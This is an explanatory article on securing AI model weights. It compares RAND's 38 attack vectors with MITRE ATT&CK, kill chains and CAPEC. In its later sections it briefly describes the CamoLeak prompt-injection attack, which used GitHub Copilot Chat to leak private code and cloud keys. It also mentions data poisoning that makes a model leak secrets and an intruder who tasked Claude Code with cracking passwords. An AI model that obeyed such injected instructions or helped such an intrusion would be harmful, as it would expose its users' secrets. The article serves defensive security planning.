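# How lists of ways to steal AI model weights compare with MITRE ATT&amp;CK and kill-chain models

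## Model weights, and the lists of ways to steal them

A weight-theft list is a catalogue of ways to steal the trained parameters, or weights, of an AI model. Security researchers draw up these lists to work out what protection the weights need. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US policy research organisation RAND, contains the main one, with 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories that range from unpatched software to military takeover. Computer security already had general-purpose descriptions of intrusions. Two of the best known are MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' goals and techniques, and the cyber kill chain, a model of an attack as a series of stages. Weight-theft lists and both of these models can describe the theft of a large secret file from a company's computers, but they divide the theft into different parts, and a security team at an AI developer has to decide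 whether and how to use each.

### What a stolen copy gives the thief

Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns. Before training, a model is a structure of calculations, called its architecture, filled with arbitrary numbers. Training runs huge amounts of data through that structure and adjusts the numbers a little each time. By the end, nearly everything the model can do depends on their values. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.

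A good set of weights is expensive to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developer also needs the data and the accumulated methods of its researchers. A thief avoids all of this and, by RAND's account, needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the stolen weights. Computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or part of a word), and the thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

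Most of the developer's restrictions don't apply to a stolen copy of a model. A company can control how people use its model largely because the model runs on servers the company manages. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described how the leading American developers use several layers of measures to monitor for misuse, detect it and try to prevent it, with mixed success. Account bans, usage logs and request filters are part of the service around the model, so a copy on somebody else's hardware runs without them. The copy does keep the tendency to refuse certain requests, which training has built into the weights, but its holder can weaken or remove that tendency by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

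The developer also cannot recall a leaked copy. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The press reports it cites are about models from Meta and Mistral.

For these reasons the lists focus narrowly on confidentiality, which means keeping the weights from people who should not have them. Security engineers usually consider it alongside integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (the system stays up), both of which RAND puts out of scope. Poisoning a model's training data can do serious harm, but RAND's list omits it because it is unlikely to help anyone steal the weights. The lists also exclude models whose developers have published the weights, since those weights are no longer secret.

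The complete weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, take up terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, points out that no engineer can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. Their size also makes a covert transfer harder. A model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough to memorise. On size alone, weights look like one of the easier secrets to guard.

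A developer can isolate a commercial model's weights only so far, because customers expect the model to answer at any hour. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the weights are handled in training and in service. During training, they change constantly and sit in a few tightly managed clusters. Once the model goes into service, the developer copies a fixed checkpoint onto many accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), often in a cloud company's data centres. The weights load into each accelerator's memory when the service starts and stay there, unchanged, while it answers what may be millions of requests. Someone might steal the weights from any of these installations.

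Serving a model also produces a large, legitimate flow of outgoing data each day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker who has taken over a server could use that flow as cover, hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Besides the size of the weights, the defender has the advantage that most people and programs that use a model never need to read the weight files directly, so a developer can put a narrow interface between the users and the files.

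### Breaking in, and copying from outside

A developer can obtain much of a model's ability without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the technique is useful to them. They object when a competitor distills a model through their paid service, against the terms of use.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It says they did so through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, resellers, chains of proxies and subscriptions shared across teams. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal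 AI secrets* (2026), White House official Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the campaigns can strip away guardrails.

A distiller has to pay for a training run and ends up with a different set of weights, which imitates the original where the distiller sampled it, whereas an intruder gets the original weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes the same distinction. It assumes an attacker who has already compromised the server that holds the model and wants the actual weights rather than a reconstruction from questions and answers. The two threats also call for different defences. Against distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers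 receive. Neither measure would do much to stop a person copying files inside the data centre.

Most of RAND's 38 vectors involve people gaining access to the weights themselves, but RAND also includes "mimicry" of the weights in its scope and counts distillation as one of them.

### Two kinds of list

RAND's list is one of those that start from an asset and cover what could happen to it. Its compilers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies, and read the public record of past attacks. They wanted to give AI developers and policymakers a shared understanding of how much security a given set of measures actually provides. The list counts each distinct way of getting closer to the weights as an attack vector, including ways that need not involve a computer, such as extortion and armed break-ins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues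 later applied the same method to research ideas and listed 44 vectors, most of them taken from RAND's list.

The other kind describes how intruders behave, whatever they are after. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, which sorts intrusions into tactics (the attacker's immediate goals), techniques (general ways of reaching them) and procedures (particular uses by named groups or malware). Its companion, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems in a similar way. The kill chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin, puts the stages of an intrusion in order. RAND acknowledges that ATT&CK influenced how it arranged its vectors, but it chose not to adopt the structure of ATT&CK or ATLAS, saying that its goals were different and that the extra terminology would put off readers from outside the security industry. It also describes its vectors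 as a subset of a broader kill chain, limited to actions that directly help an attacker reach, access and steal the weights.

### Operational capacities and security levels

Whether a developer should worry about an armed break-in depends on who is likely to attempt one. RAND therefore sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each figure in the table is roughly the upper end of its class.

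| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, far fewer resources but significant access |
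| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

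The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several. A skilled hacker group that launches an attack on thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, and the same group concentrating on one victim may reach OC3. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, according to the estimate in the definitions. OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to the most capable states.

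OC3 fits awkwardly into a scale where each class is supposed to have all the capacities of those below it. That works well enough for people and money, but not for insider access. OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher who has a staff badge but no budget and a criminal syndicate with a million dollars and no inside access, and the two can't be ranked on a single scale. The definitions note this problem, and group the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the particular measures only partly overlap.

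Each attacker class has a security level with the same number. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts. SL2 should stop most professional opportunistic efforts, SL3 cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. The wording is weaker for SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, and RAND gives a benchmark set of measures for each as an estimate of what stopping them requires.

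This vocabulary has spread beyond the organisation that coined it. Rinberg and colleagues present their monitoring scheme as a step from SL3 towards SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to make the top level attainable for American AI developers. The task force judges that these developers' current best practice falls short of that level. Members of the project have since begun to turn the level into a written standard for AI data centres, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

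### A bribed engineer

Suppose an engineer who works on model weights at an AI company takes a bribe to copy a checkpoint. The engineer signs in with a valid password, opens files they are authorized to access, and sends them to a machine outside the company.

RAND's list includes this as "bribes and cooperation" in its human intelligence category, which covers getting access or information through people. An engineer who acts alone is an OC3 insider. If a foreign intelligence service recruited the engineer, the operation may have OC4 or OC5 resources behind it, though the engineer's part would look the same to colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such a transfer is unauthorised because the recipient has no right to the material, even though the engineer's credentials are valid.

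An analyst using a taxonomy of network intrusions would write up the case differently. The logs show a valid login followed by a file transfer, and the analyst can assign a technique to each. But the payment took place in a café or a messaging app and left no trace on the company's systems.

Both accounts can describe the same theft. The open question for a security team is how many of the 38 vectors have a counterpart in ATT&CK, and whether each counterpart describes the same act or only the trace that act leaves on a network.

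## RAND's lists: attack vectors grouped into nine categories

### What counts as an attack vector

An attack vector on RAND's 2024 list has to bring the attacker closer to the weights, but it need not complete the theft. For the experts who rated how feasible each vector is, RAND defined an attack as successful if it gives the attacker a foothold from which they can move on towards the weights, even if they need several more vectors to reach them. A flaw that only lets the attacker run code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count. Whether a given flaw counts therefore depends partly on how the company has laid out its network.

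The table gives all 38 vectors, in shortened wording.

| Category | Number | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Flaws with a patch that the victim has not installed; reported flaws without a complete patch; individual zero-days (flaws the vendor does not yet know about); access to zero-days at scale |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering (tricking staff); guessing or cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access, for instance by raising an account's privileges |
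| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Weak encryption or authentication; intentional backdoors; code vulnerabilities; secret material that breaks a protocol |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Misconfiguration, or a policy nobody put into practice; extra, less secure copies; alternative, less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific | 5 | Vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack; deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain; prompt-triggered code execution; model extraction (working out weights from a model's answers); distillation |
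| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Digital access to air-gapped networks (those kept apart from the internet); side channels such as power use and radio emissions; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Direct access to sensitive systems; planted portable devices; access to devices in other places; evading physical access controls; penetrating hardware protections; armed break-in; military takeover |
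| Supply chain | 3 | Services and equipment; outside code and infrastructure built into the codebase; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the organisation; access that its leaders approve |

The entries mix acts, conditions and capabilities. Bribing an engineer is an act. A misconfigured database is a condition of the victim's systems, which an attacker may or may not discover. Access to zero-days at scale is a capability that some states have and most criminals lack. One of RAND's examples of such access is a Chinese law that requires people who find previously unknown software flaws to tell the state before the vendor.

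The vectors also vary greatly in breadth. One entry for services and equipment covers processors, printers, the wiring in the walls and office chat software, while zero-days get two entries that differ mainly in how many the attacker has. RAND seems to list an attack separately mostly when it needs its own defence. It splits zero-days because monitoring software and a few layers of protection can work against an attacker with two, whereas an attacker with fifty can often get past both. It separates its supply chain vectors because they need separate mitigation.

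This focus on defence fits with RAND's decision not to use the structures of ATT&CK and ATLAS, which also let it cover weight theft in more depth. RAND also sorted its defensive measures into its own AI-specific categories, because these seemed clearer than those of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a standard US government scheme. It mapped these categories to NIST's, but it did not map its attack vectors to ATT&CK, so security teams that already use ATT&CK have to do that themselves.

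### How the categories do as a taxonomy

*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) lists six properties of a satisfactory taxonomy. The categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no item fits in more than one, and exhaustive, so that every possible item fits somewhere. They should be unambiguous, and classification should be repeatable, so that different people put the same item in the same category. The taxonomy should also be intuitive enough for people to accept and useful for learning about the field. Howard and Longstaff acknowledged that any taxonomy only approximates reality and will fall short on some of these properties.

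Howard and Longstaff were fairly critical of lists. They considered Cheswick and Bellovin's list among the more thoughtful. It had seven categories: stolen passwords, social engineering, bugs and backdoors, authentication failures, protocol failures, information leakage and denial of service. RAND's first four categories, published three decades later, include much of the same material. RAND omits denial of service, since it does not help anyone copy the weights. Howard and Longstaff thought that such categories improved on a plain list of terms but kept most of its faults. Real attackers combine methods, so an analyst has to put one attack in several categories, and another analyst may choose different ones.

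RAND's categories are plainly not mutually exclusive, and RAND does not pretend that they are. It describes them as a division made "primarily for readability" and points out many of the overlaps itself:

- Running unauthorized code overlaps with stealing credentials, undermining access control and supply chain attacks, because it is a tool in all of them.
- Exploiting the machine-learning stack is an AI-specific subset of running unauthorized code, and compromising the machine-learning supply chain is an AI-specific variation on supply chain attacks.
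- Intentional backdoors overlap significantly with supply chain attacks.
- Stealing secret material, such as the private key of an authority that issues security certificates, lies between compromising credentials and undermining access control.
- Physical access is arguably a subcategory of nontrivial access to data or networks.

An incident can appear in two places in RAND's list because the attackers used two vectors or because the categories overlap, which is a fault in the categorization. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass under unpatched software and again under expanding illegitimate access. This is reasonable because the list treats these as two vectors in a chain. The attackers exploited an old flaw on an employee's home computer, then recorded the employee's password and used it. The categories overlap in the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines.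 The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned the company and weakened the encryption in its products. RAND cites the case under intentional backdoors and again under services and equipment, although selling the weakened machines was a single scheme.

RAND's categories can overlap because they sort attack vectors by different criteria. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept the nine categories for their 2026 list, explain that some group vectors by target, some by method and some by the access required. For example, undermining the access control system is defined by its target, human intelligence by its method, and nontrivial access to data or networks by the access required. Every attack has a target and a method and needs some access, so it can fit more than one category.

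Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, calls the 38 vectors "meaningfully distinct" in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*. That is defensible if it means that most of them call for different defences, but not every act has exactly one place on the list.

RAND calls its vectors illustrative and assumes that there are others security experts do not know about, particularly ones available to states. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks by highly resourced states that they knew of had never become public. Howard and Longstaff quote the security researcher Fred Cohen's more general objection that the number of things that can go wrong with information systems is potentially infinite, so any list can serve only a limited purpose.

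Repeatability is harder to judge, because testing it requires several people to sort the same incidents independently and compare the results. RAND's experts rated the feasibility of vectors, which doesn't test repeatability. Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, reprinted the table in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay on US policy for securing AI, and the changes are one small sign of how easily an entry can move. In the essay, alternative ways to log in appear under both undermining and bypassing the security system, and the entry for secret material that breaks a protocol is missing. The table still has 38 entries, but only 37 are distinct. This looks like a copying error and is weak evidence about the list itself, but anyone who takes the vectors from the essay should know about it.

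### A trojaned Python package

In December 2022, attackers targeted users of PyTorch-nightly, the prerelease version of a software library that many AI developers use to build and train models. PyTorch-nightly depended on a smaller package called torchtriton. The attackers uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It replaced the real torchtriton on affected machines and extracted sensitive data from them.

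The same thing could happen on a training cluster. An engineer updates the software, and the update brings in the malicious package. The package's code runs with the training job's permissions, so it can read checkpoints if the job can.

This fits well in at least two places on the 2024 list. The package is outside code built into the developer's codebase, which is one of the supply chain vectors. It is also a deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain, an AI-specific vector for which RAND cites the torchtriton case. If the package came through a compromised service that the developer uses to store software, an analyst could also argue for services and equipment.

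The malicious package fits RAND's definition of running unauthorized code but doesn't match any of the vectors listed in that category. RAND defines the category as making a system execute commands dictated by an attacker, which the package does. But all four vectors involve exploiting software vulnerabilities, and this attacker may not need one, because the engineer installed the package in the ordinary way and the computer ran it as it would any other.

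If the malicious code then collects passwords and uses them to reach a better-protected server, the attack involves another vector, expanding illegitimate access. This adds a step to the attack but doesn't make the first step harder to classify.

Howard and Longstaff's own scheme instead divides an attack into five parts: an attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability and perform an action on a target, to achieve an unauthorized result. Each part has a short list of options. For the poisoned package, the tool is a program, the action is to copy, the target is data and the result is disclosure of information. Howard and Longstaff reserve "steal" for taking something away from its owner, so in their terms a weight thief who leaves the original in place has copied the weights. The vulnerability is harder to classify, because it could be a flaw in the design of the package system or in how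 the company configured it.

This is more orderly because the five parts describe different aspects of the attack, so there is no need to choose between them. But the resulting record would look much like that of any other malicious program that copied a file. It has no separate place to record that the program came from a supplier the company trusted, which is what a defender would most want to know. RAND's categories are less orderly, but they do draw attention to the supplier.

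### Whether a planning list needs to be tidy

A defender of RAND's list can reply that it is a planning tool and was never meant to sort incidents into non-overlapping categories. A security team goes through the vectors and asks what would stop each one. If two vectors cover the same attack, the team wastes a little time considering it twice, but if no vector covers an attack, the team may miss it altogether. On this view, a planning list should err on the side of overlap.

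The poisoned package example mostly supports this. A company might review outside code carefully for its public website but much less carefully for its research cluster, where people want new tools quickly. Someone who checked only the general supply chain entry could look at the website's controls and be satisfied, but with the AI-specific entry they would also check the cluster. RAND also lists the machine-learning version separately because an attacker may need less skill with software vulnerabilities, since machine-learning infrastructure is less secure, but more knowledge of machine learning. Different people can therefore be capable of the same type of attack.

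The defence fails once someone starts counting vectors. Dealing with 30 of the 38 does not remove 79% of a company's risk, and it might remove very little if any of the other eight is easy to exploit. The company also can't add up feasibility scores across vectors to get an overall chance of theft, because the poisoned package would contribute to at least two of them. The total of 38 partly reflects editorial choices, since RAND could have folded intentional backdoors into the supply chain entries and listed 37 vectors for the same threat.

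Overlap also causes trouble when companies pool their records, which was the problem Howard and Longstaff set out to solve. One developer might log a poisoned package as a supply chain attack and another as an AI-specific attack, so their combined figures would show two kinds of incident where there was one. Companies could reduce this problem if they all recorded every vector that applies.

Listing an attack under two headings can also leave no one in the company responsible for it. If one team handles supply chain security and another runs the training cluster, each may assume the other is dealing with the attack. The double listing helps only if someone notices that both entries need the same owner.

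The reply therefore holds when the lists are used as RAND intended, to help developers model threats and decide what protection they need, but not when they are used to measure risk or compare incidents. This limit is a reason to compare individual vectors with ATT&CK and put little weight on the nine categories, because an act's category may depend on which of its features RAND chose to sort by.

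### The 2026 list for research ideas

For their list of ways to steal research ideas, which they call algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged potential vectors by a five-part test:

1. It directly advances an attacker in accessing or learning insights.
2. It is feasible, or there is evidence that it is.
3. It requires security measures distinct from those for other vectors.
4. It differs from the vectors in the 2024 list, or needs modification to suit insights.
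5. Security professionals can clearly tell it apart from the others.

The third part makes a rule of what the 2024 list apparently already did. The fourth, taken literally, would exclude the many vectors that carried over unchanged, so it makes most sense as a test for new vectors. The fifth is close to Howard and Longstaff's requirement that categories be unambiguous.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six of their 44 vectors as new and specific to insights: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in person), drawing out information in conversation, risks from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Most of these matter because a photograph of a whiteboard may be enough to capture an idea, but not a set of weights.

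By their count the other 38 come from the earlier report. The two tables do not line up that neatly. Compared entry by entry, 30 of the 2024 vectors are still there, some with slightly different names. Eight no longer have an entry of their own:

- access to zero-days at scale
- password guessing and cracking
- intentional backdoors in access control
- code vulnerabilities in access control
- alternative ways to log in
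- compromise of the machine-learning supply chain
- distillation
- access that an organisation's leaders approve

Eight other entries in the 2026 table are not marked as new, although they were not separate vectors in 2024. They are seduction, front companies and other ruses, removal of devices and storage, leaks through coding assistants, capture of reflected light or sound, surveillance through other devices, attacks on network components, and attacks on other devices. The two groups of eight cancel out, so 38 and six still make 44.

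Some of the changes merge entries: the AI-specific supply chain entry is gone, so the torchtriton case now appears under outside code in the codebase, and model extraction now includes copying what a model does by querying it, which was the main idea of the old distillation entry. Other changes split off new entries for seduction and front companies. In 2024, RAND mentioned seduction only in its general introduction to human intelligence, and front companies only in an example about vendors.

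The new test has not removed the overlaps, even within a category. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that the vectors within each category are distinct, but two entries in the same category, one for eavesdropping and wiretaps and the other for internal surveillance, both include planting microphones and cameras.

One of the unmarked additions is also relevant to weight theft. An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal parts of it to people who should not see them. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat called CamoLeak. It used prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, to extract source code and secrets from private repositories, including Amazon cloud keys. The 2024 list left out prompt injection that does not lead to code execution because it was considered less likely to be part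 of a weight theft. That exclusion now looks too broad, since a stolen cloud key could be the first step towards stealing a checkpoint stored in that cloud.

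## MITRE ATT&amp;CK: goals, techniques and observed procedures

MITRE built ATT&CK to measure how well its defenders could detect intruders on its own network. In 2010 it set up the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), which gave researchers a working part of the corporate network to test on. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, explain that the researchers assumed attackers were already inside and concentrated on detecting what they did next. In regular exercises, one team imitated known hacking groups while another looked for them in data from the network's many sensors. Both teams needed the same list of the groups' known behaviour to work out how much of it the defenders had caught, and ATT&CK began as that list.

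The first version of ATT&CK, from September 2013, mainly covered Windows networks. MITRE published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics, then added macOS and Linux in 2017 and cloud services in 2019. These now make up ATT&CK for Enterprise, the part that applies to an AI developer's offices and servers. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own collections.

### The units

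The table gives ATT&CK's main units, with the Enterprise totals that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists for version 20, released on 13 October 2026.

| Unit | What it describes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's immediate goal | 15 |
| Technique | A general way of reaching that goal | 227 |
| Sub-technique | A narrower version of one technique | 479 |
| Procedure | A particular use of a technique by a named group, campaign or piece of software | No total given |
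| Group | A set of attackers or related intrusions that researchers track under one name | 178 |
| Mitigation | A type of measure that can stop a technique from working | 44 |
| Detection strategy | A general approach to noticing a technique | 703 |

Strom and colleagues illustrate the first four units with stolen passwords. The tactic is credential access, and one technique is extracting passwords from the operating system. A sub-technique is reading them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure might be the hacking group APT28 using PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and read its memory. That one procedure involves three separate entries: PowerShell, process injection and LSASS memory.

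MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques had become very broad while others described a single trick. Much of the detail is now in sub-techniques, which is partly why the number of techniques has barely grown since April 2018, when Strom and colleagues counted 219.

The 15 tactics are:

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target |
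| Resource development | Obtain servers, accounts and tools for the attack |
| Initial access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run their own code |
| Persistence | Keep their access after restarts or password changes |
| Privilege escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Stealth | Hide what they are doing |
| Defense impairment | Break or weaken security tools |
| Credential access | Steal account names and passwords |
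| Discovery | Find out how the victim's systems are laid out |
| Lateral movement | Move to other machines |
| Collection | Gather the data they want |
| Command and control | Communicate with machines they have compromised |
| Exfiltration | Move data out |
| Impact | Disrupt, alter or destroy systems and data |

The tactics don't have to occur in this order, and an intrusion may involve only some of them. They also overlap, because Strom and colleagues describe tactics as tags, and a technique can have several. Process injection, for instance, can both hide an attacker's code and give it higher permissions. ATT&CK therefore also fails Howard and Longstaff's test of mutual exclusivity, though its overlap is deliberate.

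When MITRE considers a new entry, it asks what the behaviour achieves, how attackers carry it out, who uses it, and whether it needs its own detection or mitigation. RAND similarly tends to list a vector separately when it needs its own defence. SQL injection is a very common attack in which someone types database commands into a badly secured web form. MITRE judged it to be one way of exploiting a flaw in a public-facing application, so it put SQL injection in that technique's description rather than giving it a separate entry. Someone searching ATT&CK's titles for SQL injection could wrongly conclude that the catalogue leaves it out.

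### One page, field by field

RAND's list includes a vector for guessing or cracking passwords, and ATT&CK has a page called Password Cracking. Its identifier, T1110.002, marks it as the second sub-technique of T1110, Brute Force. The other three sub-techniques are password guessing, password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts) and credential stuffing (trying passwords leaked from other sites).

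A panel on each page lists the tactic, the platforms where the technique applies, the date of the last change and a version number. MITRE raises the first part of the version number when it changes the entry's name or scope, and the second part when it makes smaller changes such as adding procedures. A change in the first part is a reason to recheck any mapping from another list to that entry.

The description explains how an attacker can recover passwords from stolen hashes, the scrambled forms in which computers usually store them. A hash can't be unscrambled directly, so the attacker guesses passwords, scrambles each guess in the same way and looks for a match, or looks the hash up in a precomputed table. According to MITRE, attackers usually do this on their own machines, outside the victim's network.

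The procedure examples come next, each with a reference to a published report. Password Cracking has eight, covering four groups, three campaigns and one piece of malware. The group Salt Typhoon cracked weakly protected passwords that it had taken from the configuration files of network devices. In a breach of Mexican government systems, the intruder assigned password cracking to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ATT&CK lists a procedure under a sub-technique only if the report is specific enough, and otherwise under the parent technique, so a short list may partly reflect vague reporting.

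The page lists two mitigations, multi-factor authentication and a sound password policy, followed by a detection strategy. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reported that MITRE introduced these strategies in October 2025, along with "analytics", which adapt each strategy to a particular platform. Password Cracking has five analytics. Three look for cracking software on the victim's machines, which won't help if the attacker cracks the passwords elsewhere. The other two look for what happens after cracking, such as a successful login to an account whose stored credentials somebody copied earlier.

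ATT&CK is a reference for defenders, and version 20 has 706 techniques and sub-techniques and nearly as many detection strategies. But its page on password cracking does not rate how difficult the technique is or which attackers could manage it, whereas RAND's experts estimated how feasible each attack vector is for each class of operational capacity.

### The 2026 split of Defense Evasion

Until April 2026, ATT&CK's largest tactic was Defense Evasion. An earlier copy of MITRE's matrix lists 47 techniques under it and 34 under Discovery, the next largest. Defense Evasion included both disguising malware as an ordinary program and switching off antivirus software. In version 19, released on 28 April, MITRE replaced it with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment.

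MITRE reserves the new Defense Impairment tactic for "direct interference with defensive systems" and uses Stealth for attackers who hide without touching the defences. Defense Impairment started with 18 techniques, including turning off firewalls, disabling logs and weakening the encryption on network devices.

The split sorts techniques by the attacker's intent, as ATT&CK had long done elsewhere. In an older example from Strom and colleagues, deleting files to avoid detection counts as evading defences, while deleting them to destroy data counts as Impact, though the command may be the same. But the line between Stealth and Defense Impairment also depends partly on method, much as RAND's categories mix several criteria. MITRE says the purpose of clearing the Windows event log is to hide an intrusion, which sounds like Stealth, but lists the technique under Defense Impairment because it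 damages a defensive record.

D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) points out that no attacker changed their behaviour that day, but defenders still had work to do. Elastic sells security software in which customers label their detection rules with ATT&CK entries, and its *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how to find and relabel the affected rules. Records marked TA0005 are also easy to misread. Stealth kept that identifier from Defense Evasion, while Defense Impairment became TA0112, so TA0005 covers less now than it did in March 2026.

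For these reasons, it is safer to compare RAND's vectors with techniques than with tactics, and to use one fixed version of ATT&CK. The same release also changed techniques, restructuring Impair Defenses and introducing Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). But a technique describes an act, which can stay the same when MITRE moves the technique to another tactic.

### What ATT&CK leaves out

Strom and colleagues limit ATT&CK to how "external adversaries compromise and operate within computer information networks". Its Enterprise platforms are Windows, macOS, Linux, network devices, containers (packaged programs that share a machine), ESXi (software that runs virtual machines) and several types of cloud and office service. Defenders can collect logs from all of these. No platform corresponds to a building, a member of staff or the radio emissions of a server. Another platform, PRE, covers only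 an attacker's preparations for a network intrusion, many of which the victim can't see.

Even when an act leaves a trace, the trace may not show whether the person meant harm. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its visible signs cannot show intent. For example, intruders look up a computer's network settings, but so do technicians fixing a connection. Opening a checkpoint is ambiguous in the same way, because researchers do it every day.

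MITRE covers a wider range of attacks in another catalogue, the Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC). FnCyber's *Understand Common Attack Patterns* dates its first release to 2007 and lists its six domains as software, hardware, communication, supply chain, social engineering and physical security. The physical security entries in a map of CAPEC on Xmind include lock picking, cloning the chips in access cards, and physical theft. The social engineering entries reproduced in CVEFeed's *Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC)* include influencing someone through incentives, which is at least close to bribery.

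ATT&CK has no entry for lock-picking, which falls outside its scope. MITRE describes ATT&CK as focused on network defence and based on threat intelligence and red-team research (staged attacks that test defences). It recommends another of its catalogues, CAPEC, for working out how someone might attack an application. Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK's methods could be useful for cataloguing behaviour outside computer networks, such as disinformation campaigns, but that the result would not be part of ATT&CK. ATT&CK also excludes some acts because it requires evidence that attackers use a technique or are likely to use it.

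What ATT&CK covers can change. It once had an entry called *Unauthorized user introduces compromise delivery mechanism*, about a person bringing something harmful in. MITRE has since withdrawn it, and its page now directs readers to Hardware Additions, an entry about the device. But in April 2026 ATT&CK added a technique called Social Engineering, which covers manipulation by email, telephone, messaging app or helpdesk call, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). ATT&CK therefore includes some deception of staff, mainly through channels that a company might monitor.

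The two catalogues also partly overlap. For example, CAPEC has a pattern for malicious chips added to equipment before delivery, and MITRE links it to ATT&CK's entry for a compromised hardware supply chain.

### Full, partial and no match

Comparing RAND's vectors with ATT&CK requires a rule for deciding what counts as a counterpart. There are three possible verdicts, all judged against version 20:

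- **Full match:** ATT&CK has an entry for the same act.
- **Partial match:** ATT&CK has an entry only for a neighbouring act, or for a trace that the act leaves.
- **No match:** ATT&CK has neither.

Whether a vector matches an ATT&CK entry depends on their descriptions, because titles can mislead, as with SQL injection. It may take several entries to cover one vector, and an entry may cover more than one vector. If a vector is a condition or a capability, the comparison uses the act of exploiting the condition or acquiring the capability. A neighbouring act counts only if it is a normal part of carrying out the vector. Otherwise almost every vector would partially match, because nearly every theft of weights ends with moving data out, and ATT&CK has a tactic for that.

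Guessing or cracking passwords is a full match, because ATT&CK has a sub-technique for each (T1110.001 for guessing and T1110.002 for cracking). The match covers only what the attacker does. Whether a cracked password gets anyone near the weights depends on what the account can access.

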